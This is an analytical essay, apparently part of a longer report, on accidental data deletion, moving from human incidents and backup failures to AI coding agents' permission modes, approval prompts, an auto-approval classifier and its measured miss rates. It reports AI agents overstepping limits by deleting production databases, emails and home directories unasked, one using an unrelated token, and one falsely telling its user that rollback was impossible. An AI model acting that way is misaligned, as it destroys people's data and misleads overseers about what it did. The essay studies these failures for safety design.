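The trial run may have made matters worse by giving the engineers confidence in a script whose input was about to change. A trial on a few entries from the actual list would have exposed the error while deleting only a few sites.

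The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers between 07:38 and 08:01. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process. The first customer complaint arrived at 07:46. If the script worked at an even pace, almost two-thirds of the sites still existed then, but nobody connected the complaint with the script until 08:53. A pause after each small batch would have given the engineers time to stop the deletions.

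Atlassian kept backups for 30 days, tested them continually, and regularly used them to restore data for individual customers who had deleted it themselves, but it had never prepared to restore hundreds of sites at once. Each site's data was spread over many systems that other customers were still using, so engineers had to extract it piece by piece. Their first method created a new site with a new identifier and corrected every record containing the old one. This involved about 70 steps and took about 48 hours per batch, a rate at which the whole job would have taken three weeks. A second method reused the old identifiers, which eliminated over half of the steps and reduced the time to about 12 hours per site.

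The deletion had also removed customers' contact details, so Atlassian had trouble reaching them. Most of the affected customers couldn't report the problem in the usual way, because the support form required the address of a working site.

Customers lost at most five minutes of data, except in some databases that Atlassian had restored to an earlier point and was still repairing when it wrote the review. The main loss was time, as some companies were without their software for up to 14 days and more than 450 support engineers helped to check the restored sites.

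Atlassian blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised to make soft deletes universal. A soft delete marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time before destroying it. In a progress report that November, Atlassian (2022) described a planned 14-day delay during which the site is suspended and its users are locked out. The lockout helps reveal mistaken deletions, because someone will complain if the site was still in use, whereas a file moved to a trash folder can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

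### Backups that nobody had tested

Pixar and GitLab both believed they had a working backup when they didn't. This mistake is easy to make because a failed backup causes no trouble until someone needs it. Both companies had set up error messages, the usual remedy, but the messages didn't arrive. A safer method is a program that checks for a recent backup of roughly the right size and sends an alert if there isn't one, since this also catches a job that never ran. GitLab set up a public page showing the state of its backups.

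Even a recent backup of the right size may be unusable, so the only convincing test is to restore from it. The test also has to resemble the kind of accident the backup is meant for. Pixar's first checks passed although files were missing. Atlassian's tests were thorough but covered only the loss of a database or a single site. Kyoto's mirror would have passed any comparison with the original, because it was an accurate copy of a system that had lost its files. Deleting a file on purpose and trying to recover it after the next backup would have been a better test.

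keyvin's external drive may well have been a perfectly good backup, but it was connected to the computer, so the same command could delete it. At least one copy needs to be somewhere that a command on the main system can't reach.

### What a prompt or recoverable deletion would have caught

The table gives a judgement about each case, assuming a prompt that states what will be deleted. "Recoverable deletion" means the data stays available for a few days in a place the command can't reach.

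| Case | Main missing safeguard | Would a prompt have caught it? | Would recoverable deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixar | Working backup | Unknown | Yes |
| Steam | Check for an empty variable | Probably | Yes |
| GitLab | Working backup | Probably not | Yes |
| Kyoto | Backup that keeps deleted files | No | Yes |
| Atlassian | Check on the type of object | Probably | Yes |

Atlassian's deletion is the best case for a confirmation prompt. The engineers believed they were deleting an obsolete app, so a message such as "Permanently delete 883 customer sites?" would have surprised them. Steam users would also have been startled to read that a games program was about to delete everything on their computer. But a programmer who thought to add that prompt would probably have thought to check the variable instead, which is better because it doesn't rely on the user.

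A plain yes-or-no prompt would probably have failed at GitLab, because the engineer intended to empty a database directory and would have expected to be asked about it. Having to type the server's name from memory might have worked, because the engineer would have typed "db2", which would not have matched. In Kyoto, nobody was there to answer a prompt. Whether a prompt would have helped at Pixar depends on what the person who typed the command was trying to delete, and too little is known about that.

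Only recoverable deletion would therefore have prevented the losses at GitLab and Kyoto, and at least one of the two safeguards would have worked in each of the five cases. A three-day recovery window would have been long enough for GitLab, Atlassian and Kyoto, although Kyoto would have needed space for 77 terabytes of deleted files. GitLab's engineer noticed the error within seconds, Atlassian's staff traced theirs in little over an hour, and Kyoto stopped the deletion in less than two days. Even with recoverable deletion, GitLab's site would have gone down while the engineers put the directory back. Neither safeguard prevents disk corruption, so recovering from it would still have required a backup.

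We can't tell from these five cases how common such accidents are or what share of them each safeguard would prevent. The cases became famous because the losses were large or the story was good, and someone was willing to tell it. People also notice large losses quickly, so these cases make short recovery windows look more adequate than they are for a single missing file. When a prompt stops someone from deleting the wrong folder, or a colleague restores it from the trash, people rarely report it, so prompts and working backups look less effective than they are. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many deletions went as intended, which nobody has counted. The same limits apply to the deletions by AI agents that made the news in 2025 and 2026.

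## Asking people to approve what an AI agent does

GitLab's engineer both chose and typed the command that emptied the database. When an AI agent does the work, the agent chooses the command, and a person may only have to approve it.

Suppose someone starts an AI coding agent in a folder of documents and types "clear out the old reports". The language model can't access the disk directly, so it writes a request to run a command, such as one that lists the folder's contents. A surrounding program runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which writes its next request. After a few rounds, the model may request `rm -r "Reports 2024"`. Since every action goes through the surrounding program, that program can first show an approval prompt, which displays the command and lets the person allow or refuse it.

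In principle, an approval prompt should catch more errors than an ordinary confirmation prompt, because it is more likely to surprise the user. Someone who asked an agent to tidy up may not have thought about "Reports 2024". But an agent can run hundreds of commands in a day, nearly all harmless, and the prompt shows a command's text, not its effect. A person would see the danger in `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, the line that emptied Steam users' disks, only if they knew that the variable was empty.

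### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions an agent can take without asking. The table shows the main options in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and is based on the company's *Choose a permission mode*. The last column assumes that "Reports 2024" is in the folder where the agent is working.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | `rm -r "Reports 2024"` |
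|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Prompts |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working folder | Runs |
| Don't ask | Only tools on a list | Runs only if the list allows it |
| Manual with a sandbox that approves automatically | Commands that stay inside the sandbox | Runs |
| Auto | Whatever a second model allows | The second model decides |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Runs |

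"Accept edits" also allows common file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. It protects the rest of the disk but not the reports, which are inside it. Sandboxes make prompts much rarer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to reach.

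In bypass mode, Claude Code still prompts before using `rm` on the root directory or the user's home directory, much as `rm` itself refuses to delete the root. Rules that forbid particular commands also still apply. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

The agent also has a plan mode, in which it explores the files and writes a proposal before it edits anything. The person can approve the plan, ask for changes, or approve it but review each edit. The main request for approval therefore comes at the start of the task and is written in ordinary language.

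People who want firmer limits can write rules that allow or deny specific commands. Many instead put their rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the model reads. The model may follow an instruction such as "never delete data without asking", but the surrounding program doesn't enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that only 16.6% of the security rules in such files match a control built into Claude Code, and finds that the true share is even lower. Some rules depend on a condition that a command pattern can't express, such as what a file contains.

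OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar options but divides them into two settings. One controls the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally has no network access and can change files only in the current workspace. The other setting controls when Codex asks for approval. OpenAI lists three common policies: `untrusted` asks before any command outside a trusted set, `on-request` asks when a command needs to leave the sandbox, and `never` doesn't ask. Combining `never` with the `danger-full-access` sandbox setting is equivalent to bypass mode.

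Codex can also send its requests to a second agent instead of a person, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. The reviewer considers what the user wanted and the likely impact of the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer should block, among other things, destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. But it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so if "Reports 2024" is in the workspace, Codex can delete it without consulting the reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that, for its own staff, the company turns Auto-review on, requires the sandbox and restricts network access.

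### What people approve

Manual mode was Claude Code's default until August 2026. As of March, it asked people to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

People may be reading carefully and still approve 97% of commands, if 97% of the commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* reports that OpenAI's reviewer agent, which can't get bored, approves around 99% of the requests that reach it. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they think it's unsafe. Still, the 39% shows that people often object when asked one question about a whole task, in terms they can judge.

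The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users at the command line had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- Many of these rules covered every command that starts a programming language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files, Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything.
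- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Some of those bypass sessions may have run in containers, where the agent could do little lasting harm, so 25% is an upper limit on the share that ran unprotected from the start. Users can also opt out of prompts during a session, because when auto mode is available, a prompt for a shell command includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

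People also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

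That is plausible, but we can't tell from the data whether people interrupt in time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone watching can redirect an agent that is writing the wrong function, but has little chance of stopping an `rm` command that finishes in under a second. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction in any mode.

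### The study with planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

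Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, the second model that makes the decisions in auto mode. The testers caught 13.6% and the classifier 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

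If Anthropic had let either the classifier or the testers stop a command, the share caught would have risen only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate didn't change. The decline fits the laboratory work on habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

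But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. Perhaps they were already in the habit of approving, didn't understand the commands, or trusted the agent. The students in Vance's app-store experiment did far better at first, but they knew exactly which requests to refuse, whereas the testers had to recognise the danger themselves and had no reason to expect any.

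The 13.6% may not match how developers respond in real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deletion. A developer who sees the name of their own production database in a prompt has more reason to stop, and knows better what the name means. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The comparison also favours the classifier because a planted command has nothing to do with what the user asked for, and the classifier's main job is to compare commands with the user's request. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the planted ones. The company also sells the product and promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. These factors probably don't explain the whole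 gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the gap could be quite different in ordinary work.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm such as deleting rows from a production database scored 7 out of 10 for severity. The agent did harm of at least that severity without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

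These sessions involved real projects, but the evidence is weaker in other ways. People chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If the safety systems also flagged sessions because the classifier had blocked something, that would have added harmless sessions to auto mode's total and lowered its percentage. The grading model could also have misjudged what a user had asked for, which even people find hard to judge.

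Anthropic concluded that auto mode is at least as safe as typical manual review, and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. A later release extended this default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people manually review an agent's high-stakes changes to production systems. The study gives little reason to think that ordinary prompts would make them review these changes well.

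### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. The program automatically allows reading, searching and anything covered by the user's own narrow rules. While auto mode is on, it ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

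The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material step by step. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

The block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and `terraform destroy`. The instructions define permission narrowly. For example, asking the agent to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise it to delete a whole batch of them.

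The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the output of commands, so if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the person. A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to try another approach without interrupting anyone, which is an advantage over a confirmation prompt.

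### Why tests of the classifier disagree

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for a classifier that allows or blocks Claude Code's actions, based on its own staff's use of the agent. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company also collected 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

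The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

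Ji and colleagues tested the same system the following month and found that it missed 81%. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover, and how much was at stake. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but other people have jobs with very similar names.

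The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item that the request didn't cover, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. It also blocked 22 of the other 111 actions, which were legitimate.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 from real work by staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 from ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
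| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted and clearly dangerous | 11% | Not reported |

The results differ mainly because the kinds of cases were different. Anthropic's 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so each was conspicuous enough for a person to notice. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted any action outside the permitted set as unsafe, however minor. The classifier would often have needed to know who owned a job to judge these cases correctly, and that information is in the command output, which it doesn't receive.

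A second reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited a file that listed the jobs or stored items. Auto mode allows such edits automatically, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, or 70.3%. This part of the result depends partly on the test environment, where editing the list had the same effect as deleting the item. In many real systems, changing a local list would leave the stored data untouched, though some companies do control their servers through such files.

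One chore, deleting stored files, also accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate falls to 37 of 58, or 64%, which is still nearly four times Anthropic's figure of 17%. It would be wrong to conclude that auto mode misses four-fifths of dangerous actions in general, or to expect the 17% to hold when instructions are vague.

Vague permission is hard for people to judge too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people assessed whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore be cases where reasonable people would disagree, although the rules in Ji and colleagues' test gave each request a definite answer.

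Anthropic has since expanded the block list to cover actions on a shared cluster that go beyond the job the user named, and the deletion of certain resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. These rules target the kinds of error in the April test, so repeating the test might give a lower figure.

More recently, in *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the harm left at the end of 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach could leak, destroy or weaken something. With no approval step, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. The benefit seems modest, but neither the agent nor the classifier used a Claude model, and the two sets of runs used different surrounding programs. The result is better evidence about the general design than about Anthropic's product.

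Wu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining harm to judging a command by its text. Programmers routinely run `make clean` to delete files they can rebuild. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command could remove temporary files in one folder and all the source code in another. A person reading an approval prompt has the same problem. Wu and colleagues built a system that actually runs each command in an isolated container, then gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the container. With this method, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm.

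### What agents do when nobody asks them to stop

The value of an approval step depends on how often agents try something destructive that nobody requested. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. In another, an agent tried to alter a production database. The company also described this pattern in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's behaviour and safety.

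Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what agents do with confirmation turned off. They based 69 routine tasks on documented incidents, including the GitLab deletion, and on known software behaviour, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. They tested five combinations of agent and model, using the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

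These rates are far higher than we should expect in ordinary work, because 30 of the 32 versions were not fully explicit about the action or its target. It is more worrying that agents were barely less likely to act when the instruction indicated that a mistake would affect a shared or production system. A careful human assistant would probably have asked more questions in those cases.

Few actions that agents take in ordinary use seem irreversible. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude classified 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only for those, it would ask about one action in 125, and the prompts might be rare enough for people to read.

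The estimate is rough. The sample contains many small file edits, which lower the percentage, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. Claude also judged each action without seeing the system around it, and a deletion is often reversible only if a backup exists. At the estimated rate, an agent that makes 1,000 such calls in a day would still take about eight irreversible actions.

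Agents can also stop and ask on their own. In the same study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these pauses rose faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. Such questions can be much more useful than a permission prompt. "Should I delete the 2024 reports too, or only 2023?" shows what is in doubt, and a reflexive "yes" doesn't answer it. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification. This saves time when the instructions are clear, but when they are vague, it discourages the questions most likely to prevent mistakes.

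## Deletions by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway, and the agent deleted it with a single request.

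There are two first-hand accounts of the accident. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the deletion but disagree about some of the safeguards.

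### One request to Railway

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. A login credential there didn't match. According to Crane, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account, to delete anything at Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` command with the identifier of a volume that turned out to hold the live database. Crane said this took nine seconds.

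| Step | Possible safeguard | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Rules against destructive commands | Enforcement of the rules |
| It found a token | Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach | The token was in a readable file |
| Railway accepted the token | A token with narrow powers | This one covered the whole account |
| Railway deleted the volume | A 48-hour recovery window | Only the dashboard had one |
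| The recent backups disappeared too | Backups in a separate place | They were on the same volume |

The rule the agent later quoted from its instructions banned destructive Git commands, so read literally, it didn't cover a request to Railway. Crane says the project also had its own explicit safety rules. Nothing enforced either set of rules, just as nothing enforces the instructions in a CLAUDE.md file.

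Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete volumes. Crane also says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the widest access. These limits mostly control where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to control what it can do. Even a limited token for managing the live service's domains might have been able to delete that service's volume.

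The missing recovery window mattered most. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data in a volume deleted through its dashboard, the website for managing an account, but its API destroyed the data immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS could probably have recovered its database that afternoon if the API had used the same delay.

Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authorised command. That is a good reason not to add a prompt, but it doesn't explain the lack of a delay, because a script that removes a volume rarely needs the data destroyed immediately.

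Railway's staff already knew that the API and the dashboard handled deletion differently. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost production data through the same command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, and that the customer deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, and the error looks like an ordinary mix-up between two similar volumes.

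Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message. Typing the volume's name would not be enough, since an agent that can send a deletion request can also fill in a name. An approval prompt in Cursor might have worked, because someone fixing a credential would be surprised to see `volumeDelete`. But the command identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so the prompt would not have shown that the volume held the live database.

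### The data was recoverable

Crane wrote that three months of data were gone. PocketOS had restored its newest accessible backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data.

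Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery of the deleted database on Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway keeps copies at another site in case of a fire or hardware failure. According to Abdelwahab, the API call had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

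Early reports that the data was lost for good were therefore wrong, but some still circulate. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The separate AI Incident Database does mention it.

The restoration took about 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch, so most of the two-day delay seems to have been spent finding someone who knew the copies existed and could use them. PocketOS got its data back, but Crane couldn't have restored it alone, which is a large practical difference from undo.

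The recovery also makes it harder to explain what Railway told the customer who lost a volume on 13 April. That customer had asked whether Railway had any copy at all, and the employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Yet Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers have set up their own. Either support staff didn't know they could use these backups for an accidental deletion, or the backups cover less than Abdelwahab suggests. Crane's post had over 6.8 million views within days, and that attention may have helped bring about the recovery.

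Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour window and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* says the company made the change after seeing the agent's deletion. The new window would also have saved the volume that antjanlaban deleted, which is a good argument for putting the safeguard in the service rather than the agent.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and many headlines repeated it.

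The agent's apology for guessing is poor evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. By then the conversation contained the deletion and an upset user asking for an explanation, so an apology for guessing was likely whatever had happened earlier. The agent may have guessed, but its apology adds little to what we already know from the command.

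Railway confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion, so the evidence for these is better. The evidence for the credential problem and the agent's instructions comes mainly from Crane's account.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

The evidence for four other well-known cases varies a good deal:

| Case | Main evidence | Data recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | User's posts, with the deletion confirmed by the company | Yes |
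| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | User's posts | Unclear |
| Home directory, August 2026 | User's posts | Mostly |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | One Reddit post, since deleted | Apparently not |

Replit is a service whose agent builds and runs programs from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted the app's database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The app's preview and live versions also shared a database, which Lemkin hadn't expected.

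Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (Fortune, 2025). Reports said the agent "panicked" when it saw empty query results. That is the agent's own explanation, and it deserves no more weight than the one Crane received.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces an 18 July post in which Lemkin says the rollback did work. The Stack noted at the time that Replit's introductory guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes.

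SaaStr accuses the agent of lying. According to TechTarget, Masad said it didn't have access to the right internal documents, which would be enough to produce a confident wrong answer. Either way, if Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he would have lost data that was recoverable. Replit has since separated development databases from production ones, and Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore each.

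### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for approval. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

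*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the program running it replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. This would also explain why the trial went well, since a small inbox might never have reached the limit.

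The number of emails lost is uncertain. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says the agent "deleted and archived" hundreds of emails, and archived emails are still in the account. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise offers very little protection, because it can be left out of a later summary just as the instruction was.

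### Two cleanups that followed the wrong path

In *Bad news*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot (2026) reports losing a home directory, the folder that holds a user's files and settings, to a test of a deletion safeguard. Guillemot had asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave in the folder `/tmp`. Fable started an unrequested review of its own design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session switched to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

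A link in `/tmp` can point to a folder elsewhere, so a careless cleanup could destroy data outside `/tmp`. To guard against this, Opus 4.8 wrote a script that was supposed to delete only inside `/tmp`, then tested it on Guillemot's actual home directory.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the safeguard correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete. The test's cleanup step then deleted the directory because it used the same variable name as the test. By the time the developer, Guillemot, stopped the process, it had removed 700 gigabytes, including a week's work. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from version control, session logs and other sources.

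An empty folder created for the purpose would have tested the check just as well. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed. It may have, but one run isn't enough to show whether Fable would have avoided the error.

OpenAI has confirmed a similar fault in GPT-5.6. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a "handful of reports" of the model unexpectedly deleting files. Most of these deletions happened when Codex had full access and no sandbox or reviewer agent. In the most common case, the model tried to change `HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Steam's script deleted files in much the same way, because a variable didn't contain the value that the next command needed.

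The junction case has the weakest evidence but the most detail. A developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to a program that analysed stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last, the agent needed to replace an old test copy of the project. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says that the project's own script couldn't refresh the copy, so the agent wrote a new script to clear the copy out.

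The copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, and these pointed to the live project. The agent's script followed them and removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

The script had some protection against links, but accounts differ on why the protection failed. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says the script checked for symbolic links, a related kind of pointer, but that junctions didn't count as symbolic links. TechRadar says the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them.

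Git could normally have restored the files, but the script also emptied much of the hidden project folder where Git keeps earlier versions. An index of 7,221 file paths survived, with no way to recover the files' contents. The developer admitted to not using GitHub properly. A copy there would have been out of the script's reach. The Steam user who lost a backup drive also lacked an outside copy.

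### How these accidents differ from human ones

Commands run by people can also destroy data within seconds. GitLab's engineer stopped one after a second or two and had already lost nearly everything. Agents shorten the time before the command. A person who can't log in to a staging system would probably spend a while looking for the right token and reading about volumes, and might have second thoughts or ask a colleague. An agent can do the searching and reading within one unattended task. Speed also makes agents harder to supervise. Yue was watching and understood what was happening, but still couldn't intervene in time.

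The choice of interface matters more, because designers put prompts and recovery windows where people click, while agents mostly use command lines and APIs, which are built for scripts. PocketOS is the clearest example, but agents also bypass these protections on laptops. @IT's *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇* describes how, in January 2026, a user asked Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, to tidy his wife's desktop. It deleted at least 15,000 files, including 15 years of family photos, and bypassed the Mac's trash. The family recovered them only because iCloud kept deleted files for 30 days.

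In most of these cases, the command also affected more than the task required. A deletion during staging work affected production, a preview shared its database with the live app, and a test folder led into the real project. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent often doesn't. Tests by Ji and colleagues give this some support, since agents frequently changed the wrong thing when instructions were vague. But people make the same kind of error. Atlassian's engineers deleted customers' sites because they misunderstood what a list of identifiers referred to, and antjanlaban chose the wrong volume.

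I think a more distinctive risk is that agents write new deletion code on the spot. Companies often reuse a cleanup script for months, and colleagues may review it. The script that followed the junctions was new and was first run on real files.

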